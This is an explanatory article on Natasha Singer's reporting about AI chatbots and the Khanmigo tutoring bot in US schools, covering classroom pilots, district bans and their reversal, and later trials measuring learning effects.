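# Natasha Singer's 2023 reporting on AI chatbots and tutoring bots in schools

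## Natasha Singer, the arrival of ChatGPT and the promise of an AI tutor

Natasha Singer is a reporter for The New York Times who has covered technology in schools for more than a decade. In 2023 she wrote a series of articles about AI chatbots, which answer typed requests in fluent text, and their arrival in American classrooms. OpenAI had released the best known of them, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Some large school districts soon blocked it for fear of cheating, while technology executives predicted that similar software would give every child a private tutor. Singer visited schools that were trying out chatbots, recorded what the software got right and wrong, and reported on early surveys of students' use of it.

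Singer came to the subject through a wider interest in how technology companies use their power. She was on a Times team that won a George Polk Award in 2019 for its coverage of privacy violations in the industry, according to Fresh Air's radio interview with her, *Understanding the tech giants' oversized influence in American schools* (2026). Her book, *Coding Kids: Big Tech's Battle to Remake Public Schools*, came out in September 2026. In a biography of her from that June, the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 2026) described the book as an account of how technology companies promoted and then captured computer science and AI education.

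### How a chatbot produces text

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which developers train on a vast body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. To answer a request, the software picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. This basic process does not check the reply against the facts. A false sentence can be as probable as a true one, and the model produces both in the same assured prose. The industry calls plausible but false statements, such as an invented quotation from a book, "hallucinations." A plainer word is "fabrications."

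The same mechanism causes errors in arithmetic. Kristen DiCerbo is the chief learning officer of Khan Academy, the nonprofit behind the tutoring software that Singer watched in 2023. In *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*, she explains that a language model predicts the most probable next numbers rather than calculating a sum, so its answer can be wrong.

### The 2023 articles and their evidence

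Singer's main articles of the year rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

- In February she published *At this school, computer science class now includes critiquing chatbots* (2023), based on two days of visits to classes at a public girls' school in the Bronx. She called it "by no means a typical public school".
- On June 8 came The New York Times' *New A.I. Chatbot Tutors Could Upend Student Learning* (2023). For this she watched a dozen sixth graders at Khan Lab School, a private school in Palo Alto, California, where tuition costs more than $30,000 a year.
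- The same day the paper ran *Hey, Alexa, What Should Students Learn About A.I.?* (2023), on two workshops for Boston students, one of them an Amazon-sponsored lesson in programming the company's voice assistant. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology organized both, and Singer disclosed that she had recently held a fellowship there.
- Later in June she reported from an elementary school in Newark, New Jersey, one of three in the district that were testing Khan Academy's software. This New York Times article, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *In classrooms, teachers put AI tutoring bots to the test* (2023), combines classroom observation with interviews, emails from Khan Academy and Singer's own trial of the bot.
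- In August she sat in on a daylong chatbot workshop for about 100 educators in Walla Walla, Washington. The New York Times article on the visit also draws on interviews with administrators there and in Los Angeles.
- In December she turned to survey data on cheating and on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, in a New York Times article that the Indian outlet DT Next reprinted as *False Alarm*. The figures came from Stanford University researchers and the Pew Research Center.

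Singer saw a few exchanges on a few mornings, which is enough to show that a chatbot can get a sum wrong but not how often it does. Measuring that would require counting the errors in a large and fair sample of conversations. Her articles also don't compare pupils who used the software with similar pupils who did not, so they can't show whether it helped pupils learn more, and she did not claim that they could.

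The choice of schools matters too. In *It's Pretty Clear That These Math Students Aren't Interested in Learning*, Dan Meyer, a mathematics educator, called the Newark article a "rare and useful look" at the technology. But he pointed out that the district was "friendly terrain" because it was eager to try the bot and to be profiled doing so. Faults found in a small private school whose founder also founded the software's maker will probably appear elsewhere, but enthusiasm found there may not. Singer herself wrote that it was too soon to tell whether the tutor would engage students in larger public school classes, or students less used to directing their own work.

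Her readers supplied another, weaker kind of evidence. For the newsletter *How teachers and students feel about A.I* (2023), which accompanied the Walla Walla article, the newspaper received more than 350 submissions from educators and students. One 13-year-old had used ChatGPT as a geometry tutor that "never gets tired", and a professor complained of automated plagiarism. Because the respondents volunteered, their replies show the range of opinion in 2023 but give little indication of how common each view was.

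### How Khanmigo worked in 2023

Both of Singer's June articles on tutoring featured Khanmigo, a tutoring bot. Tutoring bots are chatbots adapted for schools and meant to guide a student to an answer. Khan Academy, which already offered free video lessons and practice problems to tens of millions of students, built Khanmigo on GPT-4, the large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. The nonprofit had early access to the model and dates Khanmigo's release to March 14 in *Top AI-in-Education Moments of 2023*.

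The pilot was small at first. Axios' *Sal Khan explains why GPT-4 is ready to be a tutor* (2023) reported in April that 425 teachers and students were taking part. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, spoke that month of "a few thousand people". He may have been including donors, whom the pilot also admitted.

GPT-4 was built to answer questions, but DiCerbo recalled on the podcast CRAFTED. that her team told OpenAI it wanted the model to help students get to the answer themselves. Much of the solution was a prompt, a set of written instructions that the software gives the model about how to respond. DiCerbo said the prompt instructs the model to ask questions that lead the student through what they know about the problem, and to offer support and potentially a step to take, but not the answer. Her colleagues also wrote more than 100 examples of the exchanges they wanted. In his launch announcement,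 *Harnessing GPT-4 so that all students benefit*, Khan compared the result to a "virtual Socrates", after the Greek philosopher who taught by asking questions.

Mathematics needed a further step. Before replying to a student's answer, the model worked out the problem and compared the two results in a note hidden from the student. Khan showed one such note in a TED talk that April, *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*. In it, the model wrote that the student had reached a different answer and that the tutor should ask for an explanation of the step instead of announcing a mistake.

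The order matters because each word the model predicts depends on the words before it. A reply that follows a written-out solution is more likely to be right than one written without a solution first. Khan credited the idea to an OpenAI researcher and said that accuracy "went up dramatically", though he gave no figures. But the hidden working was also predicted text, so it could be wrong, and the tutor could then correct a student who was right, as Singer saw at Khan Lab School. Khan Academy later gave Khanmigo a calculator so it no longer had to rely on prediction for numerical problems.

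Other safeguards let teachers read the conversations and used a second AI system to screen them. Khan Academy's *Sal Khan's 2023 TED Talk* adds that the software emailed an adult when it detected an inappropriate exchange, and that it capped each user's daily interactions. Khan told Singer that the monitoring would alert teachers to students who seemed fixated on subjects such as self-harm. A line at the bottom of the screen read "Khanmigo makes mistakes sometimes", and OpenAI's *Khan Academy* page said that early participants would look for and flag errors, especially in math.

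The design had two weaknesses. First, written instructions make some replies more likely but do not rule out others, and in Newark the bot sometimes gave pupils the answer anyway. Second, a student does not always need a question. Singer returned to this problem in 2026, when she told Fresh Air about a version of ChatGPT for Estonian high schools that also asks questions instead of answering them. She said some students there found it ridiculous. For example, if a student asked how to build a birdhouse, it might ask how they thought they could build one.

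### A tutor for every student

Khan hoped the software would give every student in the United States, "and eventually on the planet", what he described to Singer as a world-class personal tutor. In the TED talk he based this hope on a 1984 paper by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. Bloom reported that one-to-one tutoring raised students' results by two standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above roughly 98 percent of an ordinary class. He called this a problem because no school system could afford a human tutor for each child, and Khan argued that software could provide the tutoring instead.

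The argument also assumes that a chatbot can do whatever makes human tutors effective. A language model might supply well-chosen questions and quick feedback at low cost, but these will not be enough if the benefit comes from a person who notices that a child has given up. Singer wrote in June 2023 that no one yet knew whether bots could provide the empathy and encouragement of a good human tutor. Three years later Khan conceded something close to this. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he said of Khanmigo to the education news site Chalkbeat, in an interview that the Miami Herald carried as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared the bot to a tutor who sits at the back of the room and waits for students to ask for help. But in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* he rejects the conclusion that AI tutoring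 failed, and says that newer versions prompt students to explain their thinking without waiting for a request.

The other prediction Singer quoted came from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who told an education technology conference in April 2023 that AI systems would come "to be as good a tutor as any human ever could". The PIE News, which covers international education, reported that he then said "We don't have that today" and would not say that AI helped with motivation. GeekWire's *Bill Gates AI will be as good a tutor as any human* adds that he warned investors to expect far more failures than successes in the short run. Singer's article left out these caveats, and the one about motivation has held up better than the prediction.

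Singer told readers that Khan Academy had received more than $10 million from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The foundation's *Khan Academy Inc* (2020) grant record shows $12 million for mathematics in grades 3 to 12. Foundation records from after her article list another $4.5 million in November 2023 to expand Khan Academy's program for school districts, and $46 million over 59 months in October 2024 for district and classroom products. Readers should know that Gates was praising a technology his foundation was funding, although these charitable grants do not make him an investor who profits from Khanmigo.

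Some critics thought Singer was still too generous. In *Sal Khan sure is shameless*, Freddie deBoer complained that she gave Khan "a lot of space" to promise a revolution, when his videos had failed to deliver the same promise a decade earlier. The objection describes Khan's record fairly but is less fair to Singer, who set his promise beside a long history of similar ones.

### The argument from earlier technology

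Singer's June article traces that history to the 1920s. Drawing on *Teaching Machines*, a book by the education writer Audrey Watters, she recounts how researchers of that decade promised devices that would free teachers from drudgery, let students work at their own pace and give them automated feedback. Khan made much the same case for Khanmigo a century later. Schools that rushed to buy such machines often found them unreliable, she writes, and some concluded that they did little for results. The new bots might prove just as disappointing, or they might make errors, encourage cheating and weaken critical thinking. Until their effects were known, pupils would be "test subjects for what amounts to an experiment in education by algorithm".

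Past disappointment with teaching devices is a reason for schools to ask for evidence before buying an AI tutor, but it can't establish whether the tutor works. Singer also reported the enthusiasts' view that the old failures might be a poor guide because no earlier device could hold a conversation.

In PBS's *Schools Race to Keep Pace with AI in the Classroom* (2026), Singer began the history at a later point, with technology companies telling schools that a laptop or tablet for every child would transform learning and teach career skills. She said the companies then made the same claim for YouTube and social media, coding lessons, and now chatbots. She knows the coding campaign best. From about 2011, executives complained that schools produced too few programmers, and Code.org, a nonprofit with funding from Google and Microsoft, helped spread computer science classes. A decade later, AI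 tools were writing code, technology companies were laying off staff, and computer science graduates were struggling to find work.

This version of the argument is more about who decides what schools teach than whether machines teach well. The Next Web's *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn*, a summary of an excerpt from Singer's book, reports that a Microsoft chatbot workshop for teachers reminded her of seminars drug companies used to run for doctors. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told her that companies stepped in because public schools had failed to teach modern subjects. Singer answered that schools neglect data science, which she considers just as useful, because no trillion-dollar company is pushing it.

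The sequence is persuasive about marketing, but it groups together promises that failed in different ways. Laptops fell short of the promised gains in learning, while coding classes fell short on jobs, though students who took them may still have learned to program. Singer also acknowledges that research has shown gains from a few of the personalized learning apps sold to schools over the past decade. The record supports the demand she attributes to many parents, that the software be tested before it is given to every student.

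Singer acknowledged much of the case for chatbots in schools. In Miami-Dade County, which was giving Google's Gemini chatbot to more than 100,000 high school students, she watched an English class write short essays on free will and fate in *Oedipus Rex*. Each student got immediate feedback from Gemini on whether the essay had a clear thesis and enough evidence to support it. The students then revised their essays, and the teacher still read every one. Singer described the district's approach as methodical and careful, and told Fresh Air that nobody yet knew which uses would turn out well.

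Singer also doesn't think schools can ignore AI, since most high school students already use it on their own. Another of her New York Times articles, from December 13, 2023, was about teenagers who wanted broader lessons on AI. Its opening, reproduced in New Savanna's *By all means, A.I. Literacy for Teens* (2023), faults districts for banning chatbots "reactively". She objects to a narrow idea of AI literacy, in which students learn to operate one company's product. In *The Lesson of A.I. Literacy Class* (2026), she described an alternative, a course for seniors at a Newark charter school that the teachers pitched as a kind of driver's license for AI. The students went through the apps they used and noted when they were making a choice and when the software was steering them.

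## What Khanmigo did in classrooms, and what a two-year trial found

In the spring of 2023, Singer watched pupils use Khanmigo at two schools. Khan Lab School, Sal Khan's private school in Palo Alto, has small classes. First Avenue Elementary School in Newark is a public school where many children come from lower-income families.

### A correct sum at Khan Lab School

The sixth graders in Palo Alto were doing math lessons on laptops, with Khanmigo in a text box beside the lesson. Some tested its limits. One asked for an explanation in song lyrics, another in "Gen Z slang" and a third in Korean. Singer wrote in her New York Times article on the visit that the bot complied and then steered each pupil back to the problem.

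A pupil named Zaya told Singer that Khanmigo was "very good at walking you through the problem step by step". But after asking Zaya how she had solved a problem about a data set, Khanmigo wrongly suggested that she might have made a "small mistake" in her calculations. Zaya typed, "19 + 12 is 31 khanmigo," and the bot apologized and agreed.

Khanmigo's hidden check of each answer should have prevented this kind of error. Zaya knew her addition well enough to object, but a less confident pupil might have changed a right answer to a wrong one. The pupils who most need a tutor are also the least likely to notice its mistakes.

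### The Newark example

Newark, the largest school district in New Jersey, volunteered to test Khanmigo in three schools, and pupils began using it in May 2023. Tito Rodriguez, who taught sixth-grade math at First Avenue, called it a useful "co-teacher". Pupils who could work alone no longer had to wait for him, so he had more time for those who needed guidance.

Down the hall, Cheryl Drakeford gave her third graders a harder problem: "What fraction of the letters in the word MATHEMATICIAN are consonants?" She suggested they ask Khanmigo what a consonant was, and it gave them a sound definition. But problems arose when pupils typed in the fraction question itself.

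Seven of the 13 letters in MATHEMATICIAN are consonants, so the fraction of consonants is 7/13. Khanmigo correctly told the pupils the number of letters, the number of consonants and the fraction, which left them nothing to work out.

Alan Usherenko, the district official responsible for First Avenue and nearby schools, told Singer his biggest concern was that "too much of the thinking work is going through Khanmigo". He also didn't want the bot to lead pupils through a problem step by step. Khan Academy replied that students often need such support at first but can learn, with practice, to go through the steps on their own. It conceded that on this problem the bot had "helped too much, too fast", but said its engineers had fixed the fault a few weeks earlier.

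Singer tried the question again the next day. In student mode, Khanmigo explained the steps and then answered 7/13. In teacher mode, which shows educators how to solve a problem, it counted eight consonants and 14 letters and answered 8/14. In another email, which The Spokesman-Review reprint includes, Khan Academy said the fix covered the site's math and science tutoring section and that Singer had asked in a different part. About the wrong answer, it said only that "sometimes Khanmigo makes mistakes".

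Giving the answer away and getting it wrong are separate problems that need separate fixes. In student mode, the bot did the arithmetic correctly but tutored poorly because it gave the answer away. In teacher mode, it was right to give a full solution, but the solution was wrong. More accurate software would have corrected the 8/14, but it would also have given pupils correct answers more reliably. Instructions to withhold answers would not have fixed the counting error.

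Other pilot districts had both problems. In May 2024, a Khan Academy spokesperson acknowledged that the bot had made basic math errors, which have since been fixed, and that people had complained it gave too much help, even during quizzes. According to Chalkbeat's *Newark Public Schools considers new AI tutor chatbot for districtwide use*, Khan Academy rewrote the bot's instructions and switched it off during assessments.

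### Why the bot miscounted letters

A language model receives text as tokens, which software creates by dividing the text into whole words, parts of words or single characters. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "strawberry", which OpenAI's GPT-4o receives as "st", "raw" and "berry". The model can count the Rs reliably only if it has learned which letters each token contains and adds them up correctly. GPT-4, the model behind Khanmigo in 2023, consistently made mistakes with words of only 3 to 10 letters, according to *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024).

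Tokens are only part of the explanation. When Fu and colleagues had eight models count the letters in 10,000 words, most failed on more than half the words, and even the best, GPT-4o, failed on 17 percent. The models could generally recognize which letters were present. Their errors rose most with the number of repeated letters, and much less with the number of tokens. *CharBench* (2025) reports a similar pattern.

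By that measure MATHEMATICIAN is a difficult word, since M, T and I each appear twice and A appears three times. The wrong answer in Newark, eight consonants out of 14 letters, fits the pattern too. It leaves six vowels, which is correct, so the model had in effect counted one consonant too many.

Newer models have largely overcome this weakness. By January 2026, the most advanced ones could count the Rs in "strawberry" when asked directly, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026). Two months earlier, some of them still made mistakes with misspelled and made-up words. Khan wrote in 2026 that the models are "far better at math now" than the ones he first saw in 2022. Khanmigo also has a calculator for numerical work, so the error Zaya caught was mainly a problem with the 2023 system.

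### Meyer's criticism and the cost

Dan Meyer, a mathematics educator, raised objections after the Newark article that better arithmetic does not resolve. He argued that a moderately skilled tutor can tell whether a student is floundering or about to understand. He described a San Diego teacher who refused several times to solve a problem for a student because she knew he was one question away from solving it himself. In Newark, the bot gave the answer as soon as a pupil typed in the question. Meyer also doubted that Khan Academy could keep correcting the software one question at a time.

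Meyer thought the classroom tasks were busywork, because a teacher can tell a class what a consonant is or hand out a short survey to show what a survey looks like. His main objection was that most children would rather talk to the people around them than to a computer. As evidence, he noted that Singer had quoted no pupil praising the bot. That evidence was thin, as Singer pointed out in reply, because she had just written a piece centered on students in which Zaya did praise it. But his prediction that pupils would not take to the bot has held up well.

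Price was another concern. According to a passage from the Times article that Meyer quoted, Khan Academy's existing school services cost $10 per student a year, and the Khanmigo pilot would cost another $60 for the coming school year. Khan Academy said the computing costs were "significant". Timothy Nellegar, Newark's director of educational technology, was looking for outside money and told Singer that "the long-term cost of AI is a concern for us". Singer concluded that, even with discounts for poorer districts, chatbots were unlikely to democratize tutoring any time soon.

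Prices have since come down. Chalkbeat reported a starting price of $35 per student in 2024, and the license for Khan Academy and Khanmigo together cost about $15 in the Tennessee trial described below. Grants also helped some districts. Meyer's April 2026 follow-up, *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, reported that Newark received $25,000 from the Gates Foundation for Khanmigo licenses. Meyer asked why a product that promised to be so transformative needed subsidies to sell.

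### An experiment on giving answers away

Usherenko feared that pupils who got answers from a bot would not learn to find them. The most direct test of that fear involved nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a large Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported on it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025.

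In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three groups for the practice period. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same GPT-4 model but came with teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

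| Help during practice | Practice score, out of 1 | Exam score without help, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.14 higher (48%) | 0.05 lower (17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.36 higher (127%) | No detectable difference |

When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51 percent of the time. But its mistakes don't seem to account for the poor exam results. Bastani and colleagues found that its errors in reasoning, by far the more common kind, lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam questions. They attribute the poor results to students copying the answers, right or wrong, and so missing the practice. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Students who used it did not believe they had learned less.

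The result supports Usherenko and suggests that giving the correct answer, 7/13, was the more serious of the two failures in Newark. The comparison is limited because these students were much older than Drakeford's third graders and took the exam straight after practicing. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm, but despite encouraging practice scores, its students did no better on the exam than students who had only their books.

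### The Tennessee trial

Khan told Singer in 2023 that his organization was studying Khanmigo's effectiveness. DiCerbo later told K-12 Dive that Khan Academy had not yet run a randomized trial of the bot because of the expense and other difficulties. In August 2026, two outside researchers, Oreopoulos and Low, published the results of a two-year randomized trial of Khanmigo in *One Click Away*. The trial took place in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, and they believe it is the largest and longest experiment on an AI tutor in public schools so far.

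It was a cluster randomized trial, which assigns whole groups to a treatment by chance. Each of the 53 groups was a grade within a school. In 28 of them, students who were behind in math used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their existing remedial sessions, which ran for 25 to 40 minutes a day. The bot was set to coach students and withhold answers. The other 25 groups kept their usual remedial lessons, which combined teaching, worksheets and, in at least some classes at 14 of the 18 schools, other practice software.

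The program raised math scores by an average of about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.06 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, far short of the two standard deviations Khan cited in his TED talk. The estimates are imprecise. The first-year effect was close to zero, and the two-year average is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, though the second-year result is.

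The scores came from a test that Khan Academy also uses to choose each student's exercises, so the gains may partly reflect practice suited to that test. Results from the separate state exam were not yet available when the paper appeared.

The estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year is higher, at 0.14. Students left the remedial sessions as their scores improved, but the researchers kept them in the comparison. As a result, students in the Khanmigo grades were in the program for an average of only about 61 percent of that year. Dividing the second-year gain of 0.084 by 0.61 gives roughly 0.14. This calculation assumes that the program had no effect on students after they left. If they went on benefiting, 0.14 is too high.

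None of these figures measures Khanmigo's own effect, because the chosen grades received the bot together with new exercises matched to each student's level and a more uniform routine. To measure that, the researchers would have needed another group that used Khan Academy in the same way without Khanmigo.

Instead, they compared their results with an earlier study of Khan Academy practice without the chatbot. That study found an average gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used the time most efficiently. The trial's figure was 0.0072, so practice alone could account for the whole gain. But the earlier study was not randomized and covered a different population. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reported that the bot brought no improvement beyond Khan Academy practice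 alone, which is a firmer conclusion than the trial's design allows.

Records of what students typed are stronger evidence that the bot did little. They cover 563 students in the second year, 96 percent of whom tried Khanmigo at least once. Yet the median student sent it a message in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. About 39 percent of messages were bare answers to the bot's questions, and another 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In one exchange, which the researchers paraphrased, a student told the bot to just give the answer because the question was already marked wrong.

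Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way". *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem with another AI tutor, which taught reading in two elementary school trials. Nearly half the children left to use it on their own never did, even though they had time set aside for it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week.

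### Khan's reassessment and the redesign

Khan had acknowledged the low use before the trial appeared. In April 2026, he called Khanmigo a "non-event" for many students and said, "They just didn't use it much." DiCerbo said in the same Chalkbeat article that students "aren't great at asking questions well". Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana, had stopped using the bot in class. Her students found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and would not give them the answer. Her superintendent was more positive and said students had become much better at asking it questions.

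Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reported that only about 15 percent of students with access to Khanmigo engaged with it. In Tennessee, where schools set aside time for Khan Academy every day, 96 percent tried it. The nonprofit responded to the low engagement by redesigning Khanmigo. It now offers help while a student works instead of waiting for a question, and it draws on information about which skills the student has mastered. Khan Academy planned to give the new version to all its partner districts in the summer of 2026. It has also added interactive visual aids built with Google's Gemini model, according to Carter's *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms* (2026).

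Meyer saw the changes as a sign of weakness, and asked why a valuable tutor had to push itself on students more and more insistently. Khan argued that the bot had worked as intended for the students who engaged with it. He also pointed to gains on state math tests among Newark students who used Khan Academy. He gave no figures, and the claim is about Khan Academy as a whole, so it is not evidence that the chatbot helped.

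Khan also welcomed the Tennessee results. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he conceded that students had used the bot infrequently but treated 0.14 as the most important figure. He fairly pointed out that most schools were already using other software, so the program had to do better than that software, not just better than nothing. But he wrongly described 0.14 as the result for students who stayed in the sessions all year. Oreopoulos and Low deliberately avoided relying on a comparison of those students, because the students who improved most were the most likely to leave.

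Low use has persisted longer than the arithmetic errors and is now Khanmigo's main problem. Newark officials anticipated part of this in 2023, when they suggested that the bot ask students open-ended questions rather than depend on them to ask the right ones. Khan Academy's redesign partly does this, but the early evidence is mixed. In January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy set the chat window to open automatically, and the researchers found no detectable change in how often students sent messages. The full redesign reached schools only after the trial ended. In a separate experiment with one class in the same district, Oreopoulos and other colleagues tested a different AI tutor and required some students to use it after a mistake. Help from the tutor made students more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

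## Why school districts banned ChatGPT and then allowed it

Newark volunteered to test a chatbot in 2023, but other districts started by blocking ChatGPT. Los Angeles Unified, the country's second-largest district, blocked it in December 2022, weeks after its release. New York City, the largest, did the same in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland, California, soon followed, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* (Klein, 2023) reported that New York officials feared cheating and put ChatGPT on a list of restricted sites that also included Netflix, Roblox and YouTube.

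New York reversed its ban within five months. Its schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote in a May 18 essay that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. Walla Walla, a small district in Washington State, blocked ChatGPT in February and unblocked it in July. By late August, Los Angeles was working on looser rules, while Milwaukee was still blocking ChatGPT. Singer reported this in *Despite Cheating Fears, Schools Repeal ChatGPT Bans*, an August 2023 New York Times article that the Turkish site Konya Aktuel reposted.

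Singer wrote that administrators "quickly realized the bot bans were ineffective". Her article gives their reasons but no counts of chatbot use or cheating before and after a ban, so this was the administrators' judgment.

### A ChatGPT lesson in a school that blocked ChatGPT

Singer had seen the effects of the New York ban that January in a classroom at the Young Women's Leadership School of the Bronx. Marisa Shuman wanted the 11th and 12th graders in her computer science class to evaluate ChatGPT, but they could not open it at school. The students asked her to have it write a lesson instead. She spent hours at home prompting it for a lesson on wearable technology, such as smartwatches, and got a detailed 30-minute plan with readings, exercises and discussions.

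The students followed the script for 20 minutes and then judged it. They groaned at sentences that sounded to them like marketing copy. Jayda Arias, 18, said the lesson reminded her of fourth grade and was "very bland". Alia Goddess Burke, 17, said the chatbot "seems to love wearable technology" and called it biased. When Shuman asked whether their teachers should be using ChatGPT, the class loudly said no.

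This was a good lesson but a poor test of the software. The students knew that ChatGPT had written the material, had just read about its errors, and were comparing it with a charismatic teacher who plans lessons specifically for them. Shuman was also arguing that AI was not inevitable and that the young women could challenge it.

The ban did not prevent any of this, but it kept the students from trying their own prompts, which might have shown them whether the promotional tone came from the chatbot itself or from the way Shuman had worded her requests. Meanwhile, the district was training a group of computer science teachers to help students identify bias in AI systems. Similar teaching helped end the ban. Klein reported that Banks and his staff had seen teachers at a Queens middle school use ChatGPT to debate the ethics of AI and check the accuracy of its answers.

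### How Walla Walla lifted its ban

Singer's fullest account of a reversal is about the Walla Walla school district, which has about 5,500 students. Keith Ross, the district's technology director, began hearing about ChatGPT in January 2023. Teachers had noticed a few students handing in homework that a chatbot had written. One sign was quotations that did not appear in the assigned novels.

Ross also worried about privacy. New users of ChatGPT had to give an email address and a mobile number, and the district did not know what AI companies might do with those details or with students' conversations. He blocked the chatbot in February "to buy us some time".

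The district then set up a committee of about 15 administrators and teachers. That spring, in *Walla Walla Schools to Repeal Ban on ChatGPT and Embrace It*, a local newspaper article that ran in Government Technology, Ross said that most districts he knew of did not plan to block the software for long. Carrie LaRoy, who helped oversee the committee, described a conference where educators asked ChatGPT for films about a superhero science teacher, and every main character was male. She saw such faults as something to teach about, and said the district had "no other option than to jump on this and embrace it".

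Singer (2023) reports in *How Teachers and Students Think about and Use A.I* that the block on ChatGPT ended in July. In August, about 100 educators gave up a day of summer vacation to attend a workshop at the high school. Beth Clearman, an English teacher who had been wary of chatbots, had ChatGPT write six-word "memoirs" of literary characters for her students to identify. Yazmin Bahena asked it for a Civil War quiz in English and Spanish and thought it "did pretty well". Shauna Millett, another English teacher, worried that students would take its output at face value.

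Walla Walla's ban gave teachers time to learn, as Ross had wanted. It is less clear whether the privacy problem was settled. Students aged 13 or older could now open ChatGPT accounts, but Singer's August article does not say what the district had found out about how the companies used students' data.

### The argument for reversal

Alberto Carvalho, then the Los Angeles superintendent, and other administrators told Singer that bans put students who rely on school equipment at a disadvantage, because the bans don't affect phones and computers at home. They also argued that schools should teach everyone to use chatbots because the tools will be part of these students' adult lives.

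The administrators were right about home use. Dale (2026) reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board* that, in September 2026, Los Angeles still could not stop students from using AI for schoolwork on their own devices unless they signed in with a district profile. But a ban that fails at home can still protect class time. In the Turkish experiment, students with an ordinary chatbot asked it for answers during supervised practice and then did worse on the exam. A school can prevent that kind of use in class by blocking the site, but it can't protect homework this way, and Singer told Fresh Air that some schools have gone back to having students write by hand in class.

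Carvalho's point about fairness is weaker. He said that children with unfiltered internet access at home were "already benefiting" from chatbots, but he gave no evidence that this access helped them learn. Singer described a randomized study, funded by Microsoft and conducted with Cambridge University Press, in which students who used a chatbot to summarize reading passages understood and remembered less than those who took notes by hand. If students with home access mostly use chatbots that way, a ban does not deprive students without it of much.

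Ricardo Galliano Court, an assistant dean at Northwestern University, put the fairness argument better in writing to The New York Times. He feared a growing gap between people who know how to use AI as a tool and those "who don't know that there is anything to know". That gap depends mostly on teaching, so unblocking a website would not close it.

The remaining argument for allowing chatbots is that students will need to know how to use them. Wade Smith, Walla Walla's superintendent, told Singer that hoping the technology would go away was "simply not reality", and he has been right so far. But that argument doesn't establish how early students should start or how much practice they need. The technology industry made a similar promise about coding, and many of the jobs did not last. Shuman taught her class to think critically about a chatbot without giving them access to it. High school seniors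 about to apply for jobs also need the skill more urgently than third graders do. Estonia's education minister told Singer that the country would try its specialized chatbot in high schools but "under no circumstances" with children under 13.

### What Miami-Dade and Los Angeles did next

Once districts had decided to allow chatbots, they had to choose one. Singer contrasted two large districts in her August 2026 interview with PBS.

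Miami-Dade County, the third-largest district, compared products from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others before it gave Gemini to all its high school students. Its staff spent months typing offensive messages into the chatbots and trying to get them to give answers. The district then trained more than 1,000 teachers. In the English class that Singer watched, the teacher had given Gemini a rubric that limited its feedback to the argument of each essay, and she planned to check the feedback each student received. This kind of vetting can show that a chatbot is reasonably safe and suits a district's needs, but it doesn't measure whether students learn more with it.

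Los Angeles hired a startup to build a chatbot called "Ed", which was supposed to direct students to the right resources and let parents check on their progress. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that the district launched Ed on March 20, 2024, and that it later failed. Singer said the company was not equipped to serve such a large district and that there were questions about how it handled students' personal information. The Justice Department later charged the startup with defrauding its investors. Singer also pointed out that Los Angeles could have used Google's or Microsoft's software, and said nobody yet knew why it chose a company with no track record. The episode reflects badly on the district's purchasing, but Ed failed too soon to provide much evidence about how chatbots affect learning.

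### Randi Weingarten's change of position

Teachers' unions have shifted too. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million program, with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to train teachers to use AI. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, said teachers had to catch up with their students and that the deal would give teachers a say in how companies designed the products. Some members accused her of getting too close to the industry.

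Less than a year later, Weingarten said in a speech at the National Press Club that she had mistaken technology that keeps children hooked for technology that would improve learning, as Singer recounted on Fresh Air. She still wanted teachers to master AI tools, but she now opposed any use of AI by elementary school pupils and was especially worried about companion chatbots, which imitate friendship.

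Singer called Weingarten "a very savvy politician" and linked her reversal to a shift in public opinion. Communities were fighting AI data centers, and parents were suing AI companies over the suicides of children who had formed relationships with chatbots. Singer thought Weingarten was also troubled by how little anyone knew about AI's effects on critical thinking. The reversal matters politically because Weingarten leads a large union, but it was not based on any new trial of chatbots in schools.

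### The moratoriums of 2026

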